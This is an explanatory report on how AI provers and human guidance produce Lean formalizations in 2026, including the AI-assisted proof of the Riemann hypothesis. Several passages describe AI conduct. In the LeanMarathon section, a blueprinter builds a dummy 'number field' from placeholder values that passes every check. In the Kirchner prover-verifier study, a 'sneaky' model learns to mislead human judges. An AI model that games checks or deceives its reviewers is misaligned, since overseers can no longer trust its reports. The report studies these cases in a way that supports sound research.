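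The automatic edges can also expose mistakes. If the last line had used `omega`, the theorem would no longer depend on `factor_two`, and the graph would show the lemma as unused. Terence Tao noticed something similar in a project on the prime number theorem. An AI had proved a lemma without using any of the lemmas around it, because the lemma's statement was wrong. When Zhu and colleagues converted five existing projects, they also found errors in the handwritten graphs. One blueprint contained a theorem that the proof never used, because the code relied on a variant of it. Another was missing an edge, so it listed a necessary theorem as unused.

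Zhu and colleagues also tried the tool on a new theorem, the multivariable version of Taylor's theorem. GPT-5 Pro wrote the blueprint and the prover Aristotle filled in the proofs. After one revision of the plan, three items remained. A person found a common cause: the statements used the derivative on the whole real line, although the function was only known to be differentiable on an interval. The person corrected the statements and proved the rest by hand. The graph narrowed the search to a few items but did not show what was wrong with them, and asking the language model to refine the plan did not reliably fix the causes.

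LeanArchitect copies the prose into the blueprint unchanged, so if the description of `IsEven` said "odd", the blueprint would too. Somebody still has to compare the prose and Lean versions of each statement. An AI can help by translating the Lean version back into plain language without seeing the original prose.

### How LeanMarathon records its plan

In a project that runs for days, the plan also serves as the agents' memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and one agent's repair may undo another's work. LeanMarathon therefore keeps the plan in a single Lean file in LeanArchitect's format. For each lemma, the file contains the Lean statement, the same statement in prose, a proof sketch, and either a finished Lean proof or a placeholder. The agents share only this file and a public list of issues and proposed changes, so a person can read everything they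 pass on to each other.

Four types of agent work on the file. A "blueprinter" reads the paper and writes the skeleton, and a "target reviewer" compares the main statements with the intended ones before any proving starts. "Workers" then take one lemma each. Before attempting a proof, a worker looks for signs that the statement is wrong, including simple counterexamples. It may not change the Lean statement and must file an issue if it finds a defect. A "refiner" reviews the issues and repairs the plan, consulting the paper.

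A program runs seven checks on every proposed change before it can enter the file. Five cover compilation and formatting, and one rejects any lemma that no later result uses. The other requires the prose sketch to cite exactly the lemmas that the Lean proof uses. This ties the sketch to the checked proof, but the program compares only names, so the sketch may still be wrong about what a lemma contributes.

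The rule against unused lemmas was introduced because an earlier version failed. In that version, the refiner could not read the paper. When a proof got stuck, the refiner invented theory that was not in the paper, and the plan drifted further from the paper with each round. After about twelve days and some eight restarts, the file still had 26 `sorry`s and none of its four target theorems had a proof. People who compared the plan with the paper could say exactly where it had gone wrong, but by then it was too late to repair.

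The revised system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. Its records also show where the difficulty lay, since all 16 issues in the run on the first paper concerned two results, a bound with three cases and a covering argument.

None of the seven checks detects whether the objects in the file are genuine. Zhang and colleagues also tried to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof needs advanced number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The blueprinter created a dummy record, called it a number field and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Everything compiled and passed the checks. The run stalled later, when the geometric part needed properties that only a genuine number field has. LeanMarathon's dependency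 graph could not have helped much, because it contains lemmas and theorems but not definitions.

### Which definitions does a reader have to check?

By contrast, the tool Lean Atlas (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) keeps the definitions and discards the proofs. It is meant for a reader who wants to know whether a theorem's statement has the intended meaning but cannot read the whole project.

The method depends on the fact that everything with a name in Lean has a type and a value. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof. For a definition, the type says only what sort of object it is, and the value says what the object is. The type of `IsEven`, for example, says that it turns a natural number into a proposition. The part about 2*k* is in the value. A feature called Lean Compass uses this difference to select what to read:

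1. The reader chooses one or more theorems.
2. The tool collects everything in the project that these theorems depend on, directly or through other items. It excludes Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which it assumes to be correct.
3. It removes every link that comes only from the proof of a theorem, but keeps all links from definitions.
4. It keeps whatever the chosen theorems can still reach, plus any axioms.

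In the code above, this keeps `even_plus_even` and `IsEven` and drops `factor_two`. A reader can rely on Lean to check `factor_two`, but not the definition of `IsEven`.

Yanahama and Sannai tried this on selected theorems from six projects. For each example, the table shows how many named items the theorem depends on before and after the selection. These counts include the theorem itself.

| Project | Average reduction | One example |
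|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | over 99% | 309 to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 to 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 227 to 14 |
| PhysLib, a physics library | 69.0% | 196 to 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, six milestones | 59.8% | 23 to 16 |
| XMSS, a digital signature scheme | 27.3% | 25 to 18 |

The Fermat project here is the human-led one at Imperial College, not Anthropic's formalization.

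The saving is large when a theorem has a long proof but a statement in familiar terms. The example from the prime number theorem rests on 308 other items, but none of them affects its meaning, so reading the statement is enough, provided Mathlib's definitions are right. The signature scheme is different because its theorems are about objects that the project itself defines, often in terms of further definitions, and any of these definitions can change what a theorem means. The Fermat project contains both kinds of theorem. One milestone shrinks from 31 items to 1, while others depend on the project's own definitions of Galois representations and modular forms and shrink by only about a third. According to Yanahama and Sannai, the ratio of theorems to definitions behind a particular result predicts the saving better than the size of the project does.

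A large percentage reduction can still leave a lot to read. For one theorem in the Carleson project, 105 items remain after a reduction of 88%, while in the signature-scheme example only 18 remain after a reduction of 28%. The items also differ in length and difficulty. Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how much time the selection saves a human reviewer.

Lean Compass also will not show the definitions behind a project's real claim if nobody selected the theorem that states it. A reader who wants to know why a theorem is true needs the lemmas that the tool removes, so the blueprint is still the better guide for that purpose.

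## Can experts follow what the prover produces?

A reader can follow a proof in at least three senses. The first is checking that a single step follows from what came before. The second is seeing which lemmas the theorem needs and what each contributes. The third, and most demanding, is being able to explain why the proof works.

A small theorem shows the difference between checking a proof and seeing why the result is true. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The usual proof, by induction, has only a starting case and one further step. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². A reader can check that equation in seconds, but the reason is easier to see in a drawing. If *n*² dots are arranged in a square, an L-shaped border along two of its sides takes exactly 2*n* + 1 dots and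 completes the next larger square. Someone who has seen this can use the idea elsewhere, for instance by wrapping layers around a cube.

Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to worry about whether individual steps are correct. Whether a reader can see the proof's structure and why the result holds depends on how somebody has organized and explained it. The AI-written proofs of 2026 vary enormously in this respect, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case.

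### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is the conjecture that all zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part ½. If they do, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

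Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Earlier in 2026, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote up this result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it, and that two experts inside the company, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand it.

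The later proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. He constructed a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point of the curve. A polynomial of degree *D* can have at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If each point counts *m* times, there can be at most *D*/*m* points, so high multiplicity gives a strong upper bound.

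Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and steered the search towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function attached to one group into one attached to another. For a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* links. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with this decisive idea. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November, though the collaboration had gone on for months.

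On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. They found no comments, so a reader could see the goals at any line but had no explanation of what any theorem or lemma was for.

There was no paper. Alpöge wrote in the note that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that posting such "unreadable" material would be inappropriate. Alpöge said its first theorem began by observing that a real number different from ½ is either greater or smaller than ½. Alpöge also admitted to not yet having mastered large parts of the argument, promised to write it up properly, and said that waiting any longer had become unbearable. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge acknowledged that the timing looked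 bad but denied any connection.

Three days later, Alpöge corrected the page count to about 60,000 and called the earlier figure of 250,000 a "joke", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway," Alpöge explained, adding that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages would take about 20 months to read at 100 pages a day.

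Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged a run in which one independent checker went through the entire exported proof in under half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the day after its release and said they looked forward to the work of explaining its new ideas. On 22 November, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including Alpöge. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

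### What number theorists have extracted since

Mathematicians value a problem like this partly for the ideas they expect a solution to need. Four days after the release, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was so long, broad and rough that it was still impossible to say whether it contained such ideas. The proof's outline has since become fairly clear.

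Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean source. It starts from a sum over the prime powers up to *y*, with its expected size subtracted:

*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*

The sum runs over all whole numbers *n* up to *y*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference between *G*(*y*) and log 2π, divided by √*y*, stays between roughly −0.046 and 0.046. A zero with real part β greater than ½ would add a wave to *G* whose height grows like *y* to the power β, faster than √*y*.

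To rule out such a wave, the proof does the following:

1. It builds a combination of sums like *G* and shows that the combination stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √*x*. The ceiling holds for every *x* in certain windows, each reaching from some number *Y* to *Y* to the power 3/2, and there are such windows arbitrarily far out.
2. It supposes that a zero lies to the right of the line. The combination has positive weights, so the zero's contribution cannot cancel out, and its wave would eventually break through the ceiling. So no such zero exists.
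3. It uses a known symmetry of the zeta function. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Once the ceiling is proved, someone who knows the standard theory can see why the rest of the argument works. The atlas describes this part as two "well-understood transformations" of one hard estimate. All the difficulty lies in proving the ceiling, which takes the chains of theta lifts and much of modern number theory. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the field's work of the last 50 years.

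The written accounts stop at the same point. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a 164-page guide one day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, using Claude and two other AI systems. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from the literature, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

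Holtz (2026) published a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December. It builds on Rubinstein's guide and simplifies the analytic half further. Holtz argues that an average over the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on) is enough, because a misplaced zero would still show up there. This is good evidence that an expert can work with the material, but Holtz also does not derive the arithmetic bound that the whole argument depends on.

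The Lean code has also become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It comes in a compact edition and a "readable" one, with a reading guide. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the team apparently would not choose the shortest version for a human reader.

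| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Sernau's readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Holtz's derivation, 2 December | A short paper | The arithmetic bound |

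McBurnett lists other attempts, among them a 45-page outline of the shortened proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting. Adriazola's account identifies the steps taken on trust. This is good practice because no kernel checks the prose, and an AI-written explanation can be fluent but wrong. Labelling the gaps at least shows readers where not to rely on it.

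After two weeks, every complete public version of the proof is in Lean, and readers still have to take parts of the prose accounts on trust. Experts can see how the main parts fit together and why the second half works, but the explanation of why the ceiling holds is still mostly in the code.

Within ten days, Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This shows that the method can be reused, but it is weaker evidence that people understand it, because Axiom is a company that builds AI provers. Mathematicians are certainly interested in the proof. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

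### Tao's ordering: how "digested" is a result?

Alpöge's name was on two other announcements that day, both about fluids and much easier to read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists all three from most to least "digested".

The Euler equations describe an incompressible fluid without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that such a fluid can start out smooth and, with no outside force acting on it, develop a singularity in finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. They had heavy AI assistance, but they wrote a proof that people can read. There is also a Lean formalization.

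The next paper, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, is about blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao calls it "technically human-readable". Its strategy is clear and follows a path that specialists expected. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. An expert can therefore say roughly why the proof works before checking the details, but Tao thinks it needs more work to become a proper, professionally written proof. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean.

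Tao uses "digestion" for what happens to a proof after somebody has found it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says this includes exposition, refereeing, publication and "canonicalization", in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". A result can therefore be certain but barely digested.

The comparison is useful because Alpöge worked on all three proofs, and each had a Lean formalization and involved a lot of AI. So using AI or Lean doesn't make a proof unreadable. The Euler proof is readable because people, alone or with AI, both proved the result and wrote it up. The subjects also differ, and the Riemann proof needs far more background. Even a careful author would have found it hard to write up in the same time.

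Tao's list is one mathematician's judgement on the day of release, and it measures only how far the process had got by then. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but saw an advantage in having a human author to ask, which many AI-written proofs lack. Alpöge may not have mastered every part, but does know which ideas led to the chain of theta lifts and which choices were arbitrary.

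### What readers made of OpenAI's October papers

Torres, summarizing Quanta's report, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Each result came with a paper in ordinary prose, so the results seemed easier to follow than the Riemann proof. But only around 45% of the 722 papers had any Lean code, according to Buzzard's blog Xena. For the rest, reading was the main way to check the argument. Authors have since retracted three of the papers that had no code because of a sign error.

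On 18 October, soon after the release, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator on the social network Mathstodon who said that most, and perhaps all, of the papers were "hard to read, even by experts". This is one commentator's impression, and nobody surveyed the experts, but it fits what people say about AI exposition more generally. McBurnett reports that Tao calls its record "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. The opening theorem of Alpöge's unpublished prose version is a fair example of the trivialities.

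The same behaviour makes a proof hard to follow, because a reader can check every sentence about a trivial point and still not know which sentences are essential to the argument. In a human specialist's paper, the space given to a step is often a clue to its difficulty. Readers lose this clue when an AI spends a page on something obvious and a line on the key estimate.

The commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer says that "Lance", presumably the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's paper on the unique games conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Claude produced one, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same before publishing.

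If a single request is enough to improve a paper, some of the difficulty came from bad writing. But the evidence is one anecdote from people who already knew the field. A rewrite can also introduce mistakes or hide the difficulty of a step that the original marked as difficult. For papers with Lean code, a reader can still consult the formal version, provided it proves the right theorem.

People can check these proofs in bulk without following them. McBurnett downloaded every formal proof in the release, ran checks on them and published the results, but admitted to not having understood any of them.

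### Has anyone measured how well people follow AI proofs?

Few measurements show whether experts can follow what provers produce. For research mathematics, the closest evidence comes from First Proof, which began in February 2026, when a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work whose answers they knew but had not published. The best system in the October round received some poor scores for exposition but failed on only one problem, so some of those scores must have gone to correct answers.

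This is better evidence than complaints on social media, because specialists read particular answers and scored them. But a score for exposition is an opinion about the writing. It does not measure how long a reviewer needed to understand the argument, or whether they could have explained it to somebody else afterwards.

For a controlled experiment on legibility one has to go back to 2024 and to much easier mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models on grade-school word problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to check. Their remedy was a game between a strong model that solves problems and a weaker one that judges the solutions:

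1. The researchers train the weaker model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the stronger model in two roles. In the "helpful" role it gets a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role it gets a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts anyway.
3. They train the verifier again on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeat the cycle.

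Kirchner and colleagues tested the idea that solutions a weak model can check reliably should also be easier for people to check. They gave people limited time to judge each solution. As training went on, these people judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately, so the model had learned to mislead humans as well as the verifier. The model trained to write easily checked solutions also got fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

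It is unclear how much of this carries over to formal proofs. The people in the experiment had to judge whether an answer was correct, which Lean's kernel already does much more reliably. Readers of the Riemann proof need help understanding its structure and the reasons behind it. Training a model to explain these would require a way to score whether an explanation gave the reader the main idea, and a verifier that outputs only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot provide that. The UK AI Security Institute also found that later models can do far more mathematics without writing their reasoning down.

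No controlled study seems to have compared how quickly and how well mathematicians understand AI-written and human-written proofs of comparable research theorems. The same is true of prose that AI systems produce from Lean code. Rubinstein's guide is a large and useful example of such prose, and Holtz could build on it within days, but nobody has tested whether other number theorists learn more or faster from it than from the readable edition of the code.

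## How does human guidance reach the prover, and what does the prover do with it?

People steer AI provers largely by changing a skeleton or blueprint, which anyone who can follow it can do. Guidance covers anything they supply beyond the statement to be proved, from a complete written proof to a remark that an approach looks hopeless. It doesn't affect Lean's check, but it changes which proofs the prover tries and how long it spends on a bad one.

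### Six ways to steer a search

Suppose again that the problem is about the sum of the first *n* odd numbers, and a prover has to show that it is always a square number without being told which one.

```lean
def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem odd_sum_is_square (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, oddSum n = k ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The obvious first attempt is induction. The prover assumes that the first *n* odd numbers add up to some square *k*² and soon faces this goal:

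```
n k : Nat
ih : oddSum n = k ^ 2
⊢ ∃ m, oddSum (n + 1) = m ^ 2
```

The prover is now stuck because nothing connects *k* with *n*. Nothing it has established so far rules out *n* = 2 and *k* = 5, which would make the next sum 25 + 5 = 30, and 30 is not a square. The solution is to prove the stronger statement that the sum is exactly *n*². A person who sees this can pass it on to the prover through any of six channels.

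| Channel | In this example | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | "The sum is *n*², by induction, since *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)²" | The prover translates an argument instead of looking for one |
| Definitions and statements | Define the sum step by step, as above | Some proofs become easier, and the target is fixed |
| Lemma | `oddSum n = n ^ 2` | The prover gets a target it can reach, and the theorem follows in one line |
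| Blueprint edit | Add the lemma as a node that the theorem depends on | Agents work on different statements, in a different order |
| Hint at a stuck goal | "Show that *k* is *n*" | Only the current step changes |
| Rejected line of attack | "Stop assuming only that the sum is some square" | Time becomes available for other attempts |

The last channel requires the least knowledge, because a person can notice that five attempts have failed for the same reason without knowing how to prove the theorem.

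Definitions and statements need the most care, because a wrong definition can lead to an accepted proof of the wrong theorem, while a misguided hint only wastes time. On Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem, people concentrate on the definitions and statements. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "captain" confirms the goal, the definitions and the milestone lemmas one by one before a project opens. The agents then add all other lemmas without review.

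A separate agent translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics for comparison, so the captain does not have to read Lean. In one back-translation, for a problem by Erdős, the agent flagged that the hypotheses also allowed *n* = 0 and did not require *n* to be at least 3, which is easy to miss in code.

### How much does an informal proof help?

Two teams ran the same provers with and without a proof in ordinary language, and both found a large difference.

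Numina-Lean-Agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, a general coding agent, with added tools for running Lean and searching its libraries. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard exam for North American undergraduates. It solved 4 without an informal proof and 11 with one.

A Gemini model supplied these informal proofs. One copy wrote a solution and another looked for errors, and they repeated this until the solution passed three separate checks or they reached 20 rounds. The criticism seems to have been important, since on one problem five rounds of revision led to a formal proof, while ten fresh attempts did not.

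The twelfth problem was about permutations, and the prover kept getting stuck on one key lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the long record of earlier work was making the model's attempts less focused, so they gave the lemma to a separate agent, along with a short hint from GPT-5.2. This worked, but the problem also had a budget of about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most of the others, so the extra money may explain part of the success.

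The other comparison comes from *MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interactive system for mathematicians. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each tried the same 21 problems, mostly from algebra and calculus, once directly in Lean and once by writing a proof in prose and then translating it. Working directly in Lean succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts, and writing the proof in prose first succeeded in 20 of 63.

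The gain varied widely by topic. The models went from 0 of 9 to 6 of 9 on differentiation problems, but solved none on integrals or on sequences and series by either route. The usual failure was a leftover `sorry`. On one integral, all three models found the right argument in prose, but none could complete it in Lean.

In both experiments, an AI wrote the informal proofs. The results therefore show that having a prose proof before writing Lean code helps, but they don't measure what a mathematician adds. A human proof should help most where the model cannot find the argument itself, which happens less often with the models of December 2026 than with the models tested.

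### A mathematician, a Lean expert and an agent

Liu and colleagues also used Numina-Lean-Agent on research mathematics. Weikun He, one of the agent's developers, had recently co-written a preprint that gives explicit bounds for the constants in the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. These inequalities bound the integral of a product of functions, each of which depends on only some of the directions in space. Weikun He and a Lean expert worked with the agent to formalize the preprint.

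When the agent received only the final theorem, it often chose awkward formulations and ran into dead ends. The team therefore worked from a blueprint, which the agent could revise whenever Lean showed that a step was wrong, too vague or too large. The two people guided the agent by editing the blueprint and writing hints. In less than two weeks of intermittent work, they and the agent produced over 8,000 lines of Lean.

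The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own initiative. In more involved arguments, it sometimes split a step of the blueprint into smaller lemmas that nobody had specified, as one would expect when the blueprint was written for mathematicians.

The agent also changed statements. It found that one lemma, which covered the case where the underlying space has dimension zero, was false as stated. This is presumably because every operator on such a space has norm 0, so the claimed upper bound would be 0 whenever the parameter β is positive. The agent added the hypothesis that β is 0. The correction is sensible, but it weakens the lemma, because anyone who uses it must now show that β is 0. The main theorem, as Liu and colleagues print it, assumes that the dimension is not zero.

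In one place the agent failed completely because it could not work out conversions between real numbers and non-negative real numbers in the middle of the proof. Lean treats these as different types and requires explicit conversions between them, which written mathematics leaves out. The agent finished the proof after a revised plan dealt with the conversions in advance. The useful guidance here came from knowing Lean, and a better informal proof would not have helped.

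The size of the gaps also affected the quality of the code. When a `sorry` stood for a small step inside a well-organized proof, the agent usually filled it with good code. When it stood for the whole proof of a lemma, the result was long and hard to read. So people who want a readable proof have a reason to plan in more detail than the prover needs.

### Gauss and the prime number theorem

Math, Inc. used very detailed planning for its September 2025 formalization of the prime number theorem. It chose the "strong" version, which gives a better estimate of the error, and used its agent Gauss as the prover. Poiroux (2025) answered questions about the work on the Lean community's chat forum, in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*.

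People wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of the informal proofs in it. Gauss worked mostly upwards from the lemmas that depend on nothing else. When it could not prove something, it returned an analysis giving one of three reasons: the Lean statement did not match the informal one, the step was too big, or the informal statement was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the statement or added intermediate ones. The lemma that a certain integral is an antiderivative ended up with its own dependency graph.

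Math, Inc. credits "targeted human scaffolding" for the finished project, which contains about 1,100 theorems and definitions in 25,000 lines. In the discussion with Poiroux, the mathematician Adam Topaz said that an ordinary proof would leave most of the blueprint's lemmas implicit, so calling the blueprint "high level" was generous. Poiroux agreed that it was dense. The steps grew larger towards the main theorem because Gauss improved during the project.

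Jason Rute asked what happened when Gauss misstated a lemma but proved it anyway. In his example, someone types `1/2 < 1` in Lean without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to natural numbers, rounds ½ down to 0 and accepts a proof that 0 < 1. The lemma is true but useless to anyone who needs a fact about fractions. Poiroux confirmed that Gauss had proved misstated lemmas a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes used the faulty lemma and sometimes skipped it. The people in charge checked the critical statements by hand.

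Rute doubted that having a mathematician break up each difficult step for Gauss would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, joking that the mathematician "would have to learn the proof". Within a year, Anthropic's agents had formalized the theorem with almost no mathematical guidance. Rute was right about the method in a sense, since the formalization came from a prover that no longer needed that help.

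### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

Gauss's next large project started from a plan, called a blueprint, that other people had written for their own use. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that a pattern called the *E*₈ lattice is the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions. The proof constructs a "magic" function whose properties rule out any denser packing. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize it in early 2024. According to the Sphere Packing Project, Viazovska wrote the content of the first blueprint, and later contributors changed it extensively.

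Some of their decisions made the work easier for any prover, human or AI. The original proof ends with two difficult inequalities. Seewoo Lee, another member of the team, had found a more algebraic proof of them, which the team chose because it looked easier to formalize. The magic function is built from integrals along paths in the complex plane. The exact path makes no difference on paper, but it mattered in Lean because Mathlib's results only justified moving a path around a rectangle. The team therefore defined the function with rectangular paths from the start (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*).

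The team was still stuck on proving that the two components of the magic function stay the same, up to sign, under the Fourier transform. This involves moving a path that touches the real line, where the functions inside the integral are not defined. In autumn 2025 Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had filled 30 `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that had held them up for months. The company then stopped writing. At the end of January 2026 its chief executive told Hariharan in person that Gauss had finished the proof for dimension 8.

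A new version of Gauss finished the rest of the formal proof in five days, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). The team had expected to need another six months. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, then shrank to 60,000 after a clean-up. The team checked that Gauss had not altered any definitions and had used only the standard axioms.

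Hariharan and colleagues say that Gauss directly used their code and blueprint. Gauss's proof of a general result about modular forms supports this, because the blueprint had mentioned the result as a natural extra but the sphere-packing theorem did not need it. But Gauss wrote so much code that, in April, the researchers were still investigating how closely it followed the intended proof. Some of its proofs run to hundreds of lines, and elsewhere it separately proved that 4 = 2 + 2.

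The blueprint gave Gauss the mathematics but not the reasons for the project. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand it better and to build libraries that others could use. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the team had also set aside part of the work for a student's thesis. Avigad's *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) quotes a colleague who called what happened "drive-by proving", and describes the formalization on its own as "close to worthless". That is harsh, but a prover that gets only a list of missing proofs is unlikely to produce a good library.

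For dimension 24, Gauss received only the published paper and looked up other literature itself. Poiroux told Scientific American that it finished in two weeks and wrote about 120,000 lines. The proof in 24 dimensions uses similar techniques and builds on the result in dimension 8, so Gauss could start with definitions and lemmas that people had spent two years preparing. The 24-dimensional case therefore does not show that the blueprint was unnecessary.

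None of these accounts names an error that Gauss found in Viazovska's papers. Scientific American reports only that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. The definite cases are faulty statements in the blueprint that people had written for Gauss's work on the prime number theorem.

### MathCoPilot's editable blueprint

Steering Gauss meant rewriting a LaTeX document and running the agent again. In MathCoPilot, the mathematician can intervene at any step while the proof is under way:

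1. One agent proposes several strategies for the target theorem. The mathematician edits, merges or discards them and picks one.
2. A second agent turns the chosen strategy into a flowchart of smaller claims, each marked as open, in progress or verified.
3. The mathematician clicks on a claim to edit it or to have a third agent prove it. If it is too hard, the whole process can start again for that claim alone.
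4. A fourth agent keeps a Lean skeleton in line with the flowchart and replaces each `sorry` as the claims are proved.
5. When no claims are open, a fifth agent writes up the proof in prose.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. MathCoPilot proved nine on the first pass and a tenth after splitting up the steps that remained. The tenth concerned how a certain integral behaves as a parameter *x* grows. All six earlier attempts by the three models had ended in a `sorry`. Lean accepted the proof after MathCoPilot separated the argument into derivative formulas, bounds on the remainder and numerical estimates.

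The benchmark's answer contained the factor *e* to the power 3.98*x*, with the coefficient 3.98 rounded. For large *x*, even a tiny rounding error in the coefficient makes the formula wrong by a very large factor. MathCoPilot proved the exact formula and, separately, that the exact coefficient is within 0.001 of 3.98. The tenth success is therefore a proof of a better statement than the benchmark's. It is also unclear how much the flowchart contributed, since nobody gave GPT-5.4 the same number of extra attempts without it. The developers list user studies with mathematicians as future work.

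A harder test used two theorems from the numerical analysis of partial differential equations. One bounds the error of a method that approximates a moving wave by polynomials on small cells. The error shrinks at least as fast as *h* to the power *K* + 1, where *h* is the cell width and *K* the degree of the polynomials. The other bounds the error of a polynomial approximation called the Gauss–Radau projection on a single cell. The models had to prove these theorems from Lean statements written by GPT-5.4, by Claude Opus 4.7, or by themselves.

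| Model | GPT-5.4's statements | Claude Opus 4.7's statements | Its own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 2 | Not tested | Not tested |

The choice of statement affected whether the models succeeded. The statements GPT-5.4 wrote declared some objects in a way that did not work in the Lean version used, and three of the four models given them failed on both theorems. One of the three was GPT-5.4 itself, although it succeeded when it wrote the statement and proof together. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded because it alone adapted the faulty statements.

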